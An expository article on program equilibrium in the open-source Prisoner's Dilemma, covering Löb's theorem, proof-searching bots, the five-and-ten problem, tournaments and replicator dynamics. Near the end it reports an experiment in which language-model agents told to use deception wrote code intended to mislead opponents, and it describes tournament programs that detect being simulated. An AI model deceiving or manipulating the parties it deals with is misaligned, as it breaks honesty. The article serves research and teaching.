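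About 96,000 of the lines deal with how long a proof must be to show that another proof exists, which is the step from □ψ to □□ψ. Critch and colleagues had relied on an assumption about the proof system for this step. Once the step was proved, the result that two DUPOCs cooperate no longer depended on that assumption.

Duclaux and colleagues then worked out how twelve programs act against each other and against their own copies, which makes 78 pairings. For 69 of these pairings, Lean has checked a proof of what both programs do when their budgets are equal and large enough. For the other nine, the result depends on whether one program can prove, within its own budget, that another program's search fails.

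## What programs cannot prove about themselves and each other

When DUPOC finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, the success of its search can be proved by quoting that proof in a longer one. When the search fails, there is no such proof to quote, so proving the failure requires ruling out every text that the program might have accepted as a proof.

FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot's search for such a proof fails is harder than it sounds, because it also proves that FairBot's system is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. DefectBot's code makes it obvious that it defects, but a system that contained a contradiction could still prove every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates".

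A consistent system S with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it follows quickly from Löb's theorem. "S is consistent" means that □⊥ is false, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This is the same as □⊥ → ⊥. If S proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥, making it inconsistent.

Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but it can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot or any other program, because FairBot defects only when its search for a proof fails.

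### A program that acts against proofs about itself

If proofs can have at most *k* characters, there are finitely many texts to check, so the system can prove that a search fails by going through them all. That proof is very long. One might hope for a shorter one that fits within the same limit *k*. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that this isn't always possible:

```
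def AntiBot(opponent_source):
    if provable("I defect against this opponent", k):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Suppose AntiBot plays its own copy.

1. If a proof of at most *k* characters showed that AntiBot defects, AntiBot would find it and cooperate. The system would then have proved something false, which a sound system can't do.
2. So there is no such proof. The search fails, and AntiBot defects.
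3. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most *k* characters.

Suppose that whenever a search with limit *k* failed, some proof of at most *k* characters showed what the program does as a result. Then a proof of that length would show that AntiBot defects, which step 2 rules out.

AntiBot resembles `Contrary`, the program that ruled out a perfect predictor. But AntiBot doesn't rule out proof search, because a search can end without an answer. If AntiBot had no limit on proof length, the sentence "AntiBot defects" would be true exactly when it was unprovable, making it the kind of sentence Gödel used for his first incompleteness theorem.

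### How long a proof of failure has to be

Let Con(*n*) be the statement that no proof of at most *n* characters ends in a contradiction. A system can prove its own Con(*n*) for any particular *n*. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the length of this proof is at least *n*ᶜ for some positive number *c* (Pudlák, 2016, *Incompleteness in the finite domain*). He also asked whether a fixed power of *n* is enough, and it turned out to be. Such a proof is far shorter than one that checks every text of at most *n* characters, because the number of those texts grows exponentially with *n*.

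For large *n*, Friedman's bound is much larger than the length of Con(*n*) itself, which takes only about as many symbols to write as *n* has digits. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second theorem from this bound. If a system could prove "Con(*n*) holds for every *n*", it could prove each case by filling in the number, which adds only a few symbols. For large *n*, this proof would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

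For some proof systems, Pudlák reports a better lower bound of roughly *n* divided by the square of its logarithm, which is still less than *n*. Nobody knows whether a system like the one Duclaux and colleagues use can prove Con(*n*) in about *n* characters. They call this the bounded consistency problem, and the results of some simple matches depend on the answer.

### DUPOC against CupodTrollBot

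CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD:

```
def CupodTrollBot(opponent_source):
    if provable("the opponent's source is CUPOD's", k):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Suppose CupodTrollBot plays against DUPOC, and both have the same limit *k*. DUPOC is not CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. DUPOC will also cooperate if it can prove within *k* characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

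DUPOC can easily prove that its source differs from CUPOD's. But CupodTrollBot's action depends on whether there is a short enough proof that DUPOC is CUPOD, not on whether their sources match. If the system had a proof of a contradiction that was slightly shorter than *k* characters, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that DUPOC is CUPOD, and CupodTrollBot would defect. To prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DUPOC therefore has to use at most *k* characters to rule out proofs of a contradiction that are nearly *k* characters long.

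If such a proof fits, both programs cooperate and get 3 each. If not, DUPOC defects and gets 4 while CupodTrollBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues can't determine which happens, so by convention they report the result assuming the proof doesn't fit, and repeat their analysis assuming it does.

The difficulty would disappear if CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does, because DUPOC could then verify the comparison with a short proof. It would also disappear if DUPOC's budget were a large enough power of CupodTrollBot's, because Con(*n*) has a proof whose length in characters is at most a fixed power of *n*.

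The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues left open, depends on two such proofs. Duclaux and colleagues show that there are three possibilities when the budgets are large and equal:

| CIMCIC proves that its cooperation implies CUPOD's | CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects | Actions (CUPOD, CIMCIC) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | C, C | 3, 3 |
| no | yes | D, D | 1, 1 |
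| no | no | C, D | 0, 4 |

If either search succeeded, the system could prove its own consistency up to nearly *k* characters in a proof only slightly longer than *k* characters. So working out the result is at least as hard as the bounded consistency problem, unless both searches fail for some other reason.

### Trying to exploit CooperateBot

FairBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, but it could get 4 by defecting. A forum post, *Yet More Modal Combat*, proposes a program that looks for such opportunities first. A commenter suggested the name TemptedBot:

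```
def TemptedBot(opponent_source):
    if provable_in(WEAK, "the opponent cooperates with me"):
        return "D"
    if provable_in(STRONG, "the opponent cooperates with me"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The program uses two proof systems. CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove even in the weak system, so TemptedBot defects and gets 4.

When two TemptedBots meet, neither can prove in the weak system that the other cooperates. If one found such a proof, it would defect while the other cooperated, which is impossible because a TemptedBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. If the strong system can prove that both weak searches fail, then each program's choice depends only on FairBot's test, and both cooperate by Löb's theorem.

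But TemptedBot does badly against FairBot. Suppose FairBot and TemptedBot's weak search both use Peano arithmetic. To prove that TemptedBot cooperates, FairBot would have to prove that the weak search fails, which would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot can't prove this, so it defects, and TemptedBot then defects too. Each gets 1, whereas two FairBots would get 3 each. Another commenter objected that defecting against programs that obviously cooperate goes too far if it means losing cooperation with such FairBots.

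Barasz and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for programs that consider only how the opponent acts against them. If Peano arithmetic proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, then the program also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates in return, which Peano arithmetic can also prove. The program can therefore prove that FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with it, and it has no other information to tell them apart.

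### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues therefore let their program ask how the opponent treats somebody else. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent_source):
    if (provable_in(PA, "the opponent cooperates with me")
        and provable_in(PA_PLUS_1, "the opponent defects against DefectBot")):
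        return "C"
    return "D"
```

PA is Peano arithmetic, and PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

FairBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test only because the test uses PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof in PA fails. PA can't prove that this search fails, but PA+1 can, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. PA can still prove that PrudentBot's search in PA+1 succeeds, because the proof that search finds can be checked in PA. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot will cooperate if PrudentBot finds a proof in PA that FairBot does. Löb's theorem then applies as it does to two FairBots, and both cooperate.

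If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy:

| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff | Payoff with PA for both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Its own copy | 3 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot can safely use an even stronger system for the DefectBot test, which lets it cooperate with more opponents. But programs that rely on stronger systems are harder to reason about. For example, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because a search in PA+1 fails, and Barasz and colleagues prove this defection in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Filan raised a related concern on AXRP, that programmers have to coordinate on proof systems because a program that uses too strong a system is difficult for others to prove things about.

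The bounded consistency problem affects a version of PrudentBot whose proofs must fit within a budget. Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the same proof system and budget for both tests. It always exploits CooperateBot. Against DUPOC, CIMCIC and its own copy, it cooperates if proofs of failed searches fit within the budget, and otherwise both programs defect. So nobody yet knows whether two copies of this version cooperate.

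### "If I defected, would you still cooperate?"

A program designed to exploit only unconditional cooperators would ideally check whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. PrudentBot instead checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, a different program. As Filan and Oesterheld discussed on AXRP, this tests the wrong hypothetical.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose an opponent defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everything else. PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 3, but would get 4 by defecting. If an opponent instead cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and otherwise acts like FairBot, PrudentBot defects, so the opponent defects too. Each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

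Filan suggested a program that first searches for a proof of "if I defect, the opponent cooperates", and defects if it finds one. Suppose it otherwise uses CIMCIC's test and cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". This program defects against CooperateBot, as intended.

When the program plays an exact copy of itself, both take the same action, so "if I defect, my copy cooperates" is true only if both cooperate. A proof of this statement would make both defect, which would make the statement false, so a sound system cannot prove it. AntiBot's situation is the same with the actions exchanged. The program then moves on to the statement in CIMCIC's test, which is trivially provable for a copy, and both cooperate.

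The program and FairBot both defect, because FairBot would have to prove that the program's first search fails, and it can't do that in the same proof system. Oesterheld pointed out on AXRP that, in general, a program that can't prove its own proof system consistent can't rule out that every search for a proof succeeds.

The test also depends on what "if" means. In logic, "if I defect, the opponent cooperates" is true whenever the program cooperates, whatever the opponent does. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* gives an example that doesn't involve a game. A sender considers whether the receiver would get a bit of information even if the sender sent no message. If the sender already knows it is sending one, then "if I don't send a message, the receiver will get the bit" and "if I don't send a message, the receiver won't get the bit" are both trivially true.

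### The five-and-ten problem

This can lead a program to a bad decision based on a valid proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

"If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*."

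If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. To see how the search can succeed, let *P* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
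3. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's system can prove this from the code, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves *P*.

If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls such a proof spurious. The proof contains no mistake, and its prediction about the $10 is never wrong, because the agent never takes the $10.

The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that defecting scores more than cooperating, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays its copy, each would get 3 if both cooperated. But if the statement "if I defect, I get 1, and if I cooperate, I get 0" is provable, both copies defect and get 1. The first half of the statement is then true, and the second half is vacuously true because neither cooperates. Since the program can so prove that the statement is true if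 it is provable, Löb's theorem implies that the statement is provable, and both defect.

Benja Fallenstein noticed this problem first, according to the forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The post gives an example in updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen in advance. A malicious proof searcher gives the agent a spurious but valid proof, and the agent acts on it. Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies the same failure in proof-searching agents with "too much self-knowledge".

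### Proposed remedies

The agent could search for short proofs first and act on the first comparison it finds. In the example it would then take the $10, because it is very easy to prove what each choice really pays. But *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer as the environment becomes more complicated. In an environment that is hard to predict, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

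Another idea is to use probabilities. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't calculate what it would get if it did, because the calculation divides zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but may give a silly answer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. When it considers that action, it concludes that it must be damaged and should pay to have itself reset, even though the cause of the action is irrelevant to what the action would achieve.

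An agent can also learn by experience if it takes every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This is often enough, but an action taken rarely and at random may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an applicant for a job as a security guard is interviewed by someone who can read the applicant's source code. A single unpredictable theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may see no point in punishing it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. An opponent that reads a program's code can likewise treat a rare, random defection differently from a reliable one.

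A more direct remedy is for the agent to act contrary to any proof about which action it will take. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as a willingness to defy such proofs. If the proof system is sound, it then contains no proof of which action the agent will take, so the agent never dismisses an action because it has proved that it won't take it. This is a serious drawback in the program game, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove will cooperate, and so defects against this agent.

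Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the length of proofs could separate real consequences from spurious ones. The idea is roughly to accept "if *A*, then *B*" when it has a much shorter proof than "not *A*" does. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that can take action 1 or action 2. Action 2 always yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

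Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10, but Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 0 by the following argument. If the agent took action 1, Peano arithmetic would have proved that action 1 pays 10. By checking the agent's proof, Peano arithmetic would also prove that the agent takes action 1. It would therefore prove that the payoff is 10, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent, and action 1 would pay 0. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Peano arithmetic has no proof that the agent doesn't take action 1, so Garrabrant's test accepts the wrong prediction.

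### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

Trying to exploit CooperateBot assumes that a good program should do so. Barasz and colleagues argue that it should, and that people think otherwise only because they imagine CooperateBot as a trusting person. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but you know this mutation is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to return its cooperation by going out and spreading it.

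Oesterheld is less sure. On AXRP he described a player who chooses a program at random from a hierarchy. The lowest program is CooperateBot, and each program above it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the program one level down. A program that reads CooperateBot's source might be in the real game or in a simulation run by a program higher in the hierarchy.

For example, suppose the player submits CooperateBot with probability 0.05, and each higher program with 95 per cent of the probability of the one below it. An opponent that cooperates with the whole hierarchy gets 3. An opponent that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 when it meets CooperateBot, but loses 3 when it meets the next program up, which tests whether opponents exploit CooperateBot. These meetings have probabilities 0.05 and 0.0475, so the opponent averages about 2.91, which is less than it would get by always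 cooperating.

Filan objected that most things in the world are not strategic. A program that took this argument seriously would have to consider what else a water bottle could have been if physics were different. Oesterheld replied that the answer depends on whether there is reason to believe someone is simulating how the program treats the water bottle. In a tournament, he would mostly try to exploit CooperateBots. He guessed that perhaps 30 per cent of the entries don't work, while very few belong to a clever hierarchy. He would be more careful if he knew the opponent's author had published on program equilibrium.

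The disagreement is therefore mostly about which opponents a program is likely to meet. Barasz and colleagues accept that one might negotiate with a virus if it could predict its host's behaviour and base its mutations on the prediction.

In a repeated game, a player can test whether its opponent cooperates unconditionally. Tit for tat always cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but a suspicious player could defect once in round 20 and see whether the opponent retaliates. A program in a one-shot game takes only one action, so it can't test its opponent this way. Its author can add special checks, such as defecting against any opponent that never reads its input, but Oesterheld considers these tricks rather than a principled solution.

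### Why there is no best program

No program does best against every opponent. For any program *X*, some opponent defects against *X* and cooperates with everything else. *X* gets at most 1 against this opponent, while DefectBot gets 4. If *X* is DefectBot, a copy of it with an extra space in its code gets 4 instead. Barasz and colleagues relate this to earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992) about game-playing Turing machines with access to each other's source code.

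To exclude opponents that react to irrelevant details of a program's text, Barasz and colleagues consider only modal agents. These programs act on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler modal agents, so they treat any two programs alike if Peano arithmetic can prove that the two always act alike. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not. Even among modal agents, Barasz and colleagues find three obstacles to defining a best program.

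Opponents can reward bad behaviour. TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. In general, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

It is also unclear which weaknesses should count, because whether a program can be exploited depends on which opponents are allowed. JustBot, for example, cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot, since JustBot's text is different. No modal agent can exploit it, because JustBot always acts as FairBot does.

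Finally, every modal agent is limited in what it can predict. WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each whole number *K*, that act like FairBot but are harder to reason about as *K* increases. To prove that WaitFairBot cooperates, an opponent needs a proof system that includes the consistency of PA+*K*. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once *K* is large enough. A stronger proof system only raises the *K* at which this happens.

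Barasz and colleagues expect a program to meet opponents like CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot far more often than TrollBot or JustBot, and they consider PrudentBot good enough against the more common opponents. They don't rule out a useful definition of the best program, but they leave open how to turn their expectation about opponents into a formal criterion.

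## How differently built programs fare against each other

Most of the programs that cooperate with their own copies do so in different ways, and players who write their programs independently may not choose the same method. So it matters whether a program that simulates its opponent will cooperate with one that searches for proofs.

### Simulation against proof

Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the two methods are compatible. Suppose player 1 submits FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Player 2 submits εGroundedFairBot, which usually runs its opponent and copies the result. Let *P* be "εGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot".

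1. If *P* has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does εGroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if *P* is provable, it is true. The proof system can show this from the code of the two programs, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves *P*. FairBot finds the proof, and both programs cooperate.

εGroundedFairBot runs FairBot, but FairBot searches for proofs rather than running other programs, so there is no infinite regress. If FairBot has a limit on proof length, the simulation always ends, though it may take as long as FairBot's whole search.

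CIMCIC looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. Step 2 is already that proof, so the argument doesn't use Löb's theorem.

These proofs are about a program that acts at random, but Peano arithmetic has no term for randomness. Oesterheld therefore gives εGroundedFairBot an endless string of random bits and has it cooperate outright if the first *n* bits are all 0, which happens with probability ε = 2⁻ⁿ. A proof then needs to consider only two cases, strings that begin with *n* zeros and strings that don't.

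PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with εGroundedFairBot. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that PrudentBot only has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, a θ of 0.95 gives both players 3. A θ of 0.96 makes PrudentBot defect, and the players average 1.15 and 0.95, as if PrudentBot were DefectBot. PrudentBot's author has to choose θ without knowing which ε the other player will use, so a value well below 1 is safer.

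With this change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of them.

Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem suggests that this is harmless for FairBot, but the limits matter more for PrudentBot, whose bounded version may not even cooperate with a copy of itself.

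### What people submitted

Alex Mennen ran an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong in 2013. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played one round against every other entry. It received its opponent's source and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Programs couldn't read files, so a program that needed its own source had to be a quine. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had defected.

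The tournament had 21 entries, and the top three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner scored 39 points by defecting about 80 per cent of the time. Luck strongly affected the results. Three people submitted versions of CooperateBot that behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader later ran the tournament another 100 times, and the winner came third with an average of 35.0 points.

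The program with the best average, 37.1, cooperated with CooperateBot and waited nine seconds before defecting against almost everything else. Its author hoped that opponents that simulated it would run out of time. A variant of εGroundedFairBot came second, with 36.2. It had an extra check meant to make it defect against programs that didn't properly simulate their opponents. Its author expected it to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them, but in the original tournament it defected in every match.

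Several entrants used simulation, and some added a timer so that their program could defect if an opponent ran too slowly. Others relied on crude text matching. One entry cooperated with the εGroundedFairBot variant because the variant's code contained the word "quine", but the variant defected. Oesterheld recalled on AXRP that a winning program had contained the right words and defected anyway, and this variant may be that program.

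A 2014 follow-up used a repeated game of 100 rounds in which programs could simulate each other before every move. The most successful of the 11 entries simulated later rounds to check whether their opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. Such simulations can end even when both programs use them, because each one looks at a later round and the game has a last round. In 963 of 1,000 runs of the tournament, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated throughout and tied.

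The prediction-market site Manifold later hosted a contest, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, in which people could also bet on the winner. Each entry was at most 240 characters of JavaScript, and each match lasted between 1 and 100 rounds. Each program received its own source code and its opponent's, so it didn't need a quine. It also received the history of the match and a function for running code. The organiser disqualified any program that took more than a second to answer. Of the 62 submissions, 42 remained, and at least eight of the others had syntax errors.

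The winner was a simulator that scored 85 points. If all 42 programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 84, but the actual average was 59.5. The winner simulated what its opponent would do in the current round, and in the next two rounds if the winner defected twice. If the opponent would cooperate in the current round and defect in the next two, the winner played tit for tat, because the opponent would cooperate but punish defection. Otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited CooperateBot, which came last with 42 points, and cooperated with tit for tat, which came tenth with 66.

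The winner avoided the regress by giving the simulated opponent the source code of tit for tat instead of its own. If the opponent also ran a simulation, it would simulate tit for tat, which doesn't simulate anything. The drawback is that the simulation shows how the opponent treats tit for tat rather than how it treats the winner. An opponent could have exploited this, but the winner's code was secret until entries had closed.

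The winner also had to hide the simulation. The organiser's simulation function ran code slightly differently from the real game, so a program could detect that it was being simulated. One entrant wrote a program that would use this difference to shut down the whole tournament if anyone simulated it, which would have disqualified the simulator. The winner included its own version of the function without the difference.

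The second-place program and Filan's third-place program both contained prepared responses to particular opponents. Some entrants also submitted programs that cooperated only with certain other entries, and four of these helped the winner. According to the winner's author, the top five would have finished in the same order without this help. Filan said on AXRP that he realised only afterwards that he should have used his spare entries to support his main one and then bet on it.

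### Why the tournaments are weak evidence about equilibria

A program equilibrium requires each program to be a best reply to the other. A tournament measures how a program does on average against the programs people happened to submit. At least seven of the 21 programs in the 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code, and defecting is the best reply to them. A program that always defects could still do badly in a tournament full of FairBots.

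The 2013 winner wouldn't be a best reply to a program that runs its opponent once and copies the result. With the standard payoffs, the winner would average about 1.4 against that program, while a program that always cooperates would get 3.

Prizes for the highest rank also change which strategies make sense. In 2013, making an opponent run out of time didn't earn a defector any more points, but it lowered the opponent's score by a point, which was useful to a player who wanted to finish first. Similarly, a program that sacrifices itself for another entry makes sense only if its author benefits when the other entry wins.

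Filan thought simple text checks were better than nothing when programs had to be short and fast. Oesterheld replied that these checks don't really reflect the strategic situation. The tournaments are better evidence about practical obstacles. Many people make programming errors, simulators need protection from hostile opponents, and a program designed to cooperate with sophisticated opponents may not meet any.

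### Programs written by language models

Language models can write such programs quickly and revise them after each game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models can predict what a program will do from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked 12 models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then replaced the names of the strategies, and finally every name in the code, so that the models couldn't rely on labels such as "tit for tat".

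| Model | Original code | Strategy names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The last three models in the table did this well only when the prompt told them to reason step by step. Without that instruction, Mistral Small got 40.2 per cent on the original code, which is worse than chance. Models were also less accurate about strategies that act at random. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. But the task is easier than predicting an opponent in a program game, because an opponent that always cooperates does so whatever the strategy is.

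In the main experiment, two Kimi K2 agents played each other. Each agent described a strategy in words and then wrote it as a Python program, which received the other program's source. The programs played ten rounds of a game, and the agents then read each other's code and wrote new programs. Each run had ten of these cycles, and each pairing had ten runs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each agent one of three instructions: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where it helped.

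The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Agents with the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Those with the deceptive instruction tried most often to exploit their opponents, but didn't score substantially more than them. They were also the only ones that often wrote code intended to mislead. One of them wrote a Coin Game program that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move, but it assumed the opponent was greedy instead of running the opponent's code.

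The programs examined their opponent's source most in the first of the ten games and much less afterwards. The agents could read the last program before writing the next, so they could adapt even if their programs didn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat, while in the Coin Game they became more complex. Much of the cooperation therefore came from repetition, which can support cooperation even when nobody can read any code. The experiment gives little evidence about whether language models would find a program like FairBot for a game played once.

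Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population of the three types of agent. In this model, known as replicator dynamics, a type grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. If *xᵢ* is the share of type *i*, its rate of change is

*xᵢ* × (average payoff of type *i* − average payoff of the population).

In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and one of only deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the initial mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program. Each population was stable against the other two types of agent, but not against every program someone could submit, and all three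 types were based on the same model.

### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues applied the same population model to a fixed library of programs, and proved how each would act against each other. Their library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that simulate their opponent:

- TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
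- OBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

DBot, OBot and EBot come from the 2013 tournament. The table shows each row program's payoff against each column program when DUPOC and CUPOD have the same large budget. It uses the standard payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs that are all 1 lower, which doesn't affect the equilibria.

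| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **DBot** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0* | 3 |
| **OBot** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **EBot** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0* | 3 |
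| **DUPOC** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4* | 1 | 4* | 3 | 4 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The starred results depend on the bounded consistency problem. The table shows the case where a proof that a search failed doesn't fit within the budget. If it does fit, both programs cooperate.

Players may also choose their programs at random, with fixed probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria of this kind and found three groups:

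| Programs that players use | Probability that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC, alone or with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 1 | 3 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 2.5 |
| DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 | 1 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. The payoff table shows why. Suppose player 2 uses CooperateBot with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t*, and DUPOC the rest of the time. If player 1 also uses one of these programs, both cooperate and player 1 gets 3. No other program may do better, which leads to two conditions:

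- DefectBot would get 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against the others, an average of 1 + 3*c*. So *c* can be at most 2/3.
- OBot would get 3 against CooperateBot, 4 against TitForTatBot and 1 against DUPOC, an average of 1 + 2*c* + 3*t*. So 2*c* + 3*t* can be at most 2.

Under both conditions, *c* and *t* can total at most 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DUPOC. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can be part of a cooperative equilibrium only because DUPOC makes it unprofitable to submit a program that exploits them.

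Duclaux and colleagues then simulated replicator dynamics from 1,000 starting populations, drawn uniformly at random from all possible mixtures. Every population reached full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. In 955 of the runs, DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived. DUPOC survived in every run and made up at least 15 per cent of the final population.

This result depends partly on which programs are in the library. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with one fewer program, with two more, and with four more. All four libraries had equilibria with the same three probabilities of mutual cooperation. But adding two programs that each defect only against one particular text reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 per cent. One of these programs, DupocTrollBot, defects against DUPOC and cooperates with everyone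 else, including DefectBot. DefectBot gets 4 against it and DUPOC gets only 1, so DUPOC sometimes failed to spread in a population of defectors.

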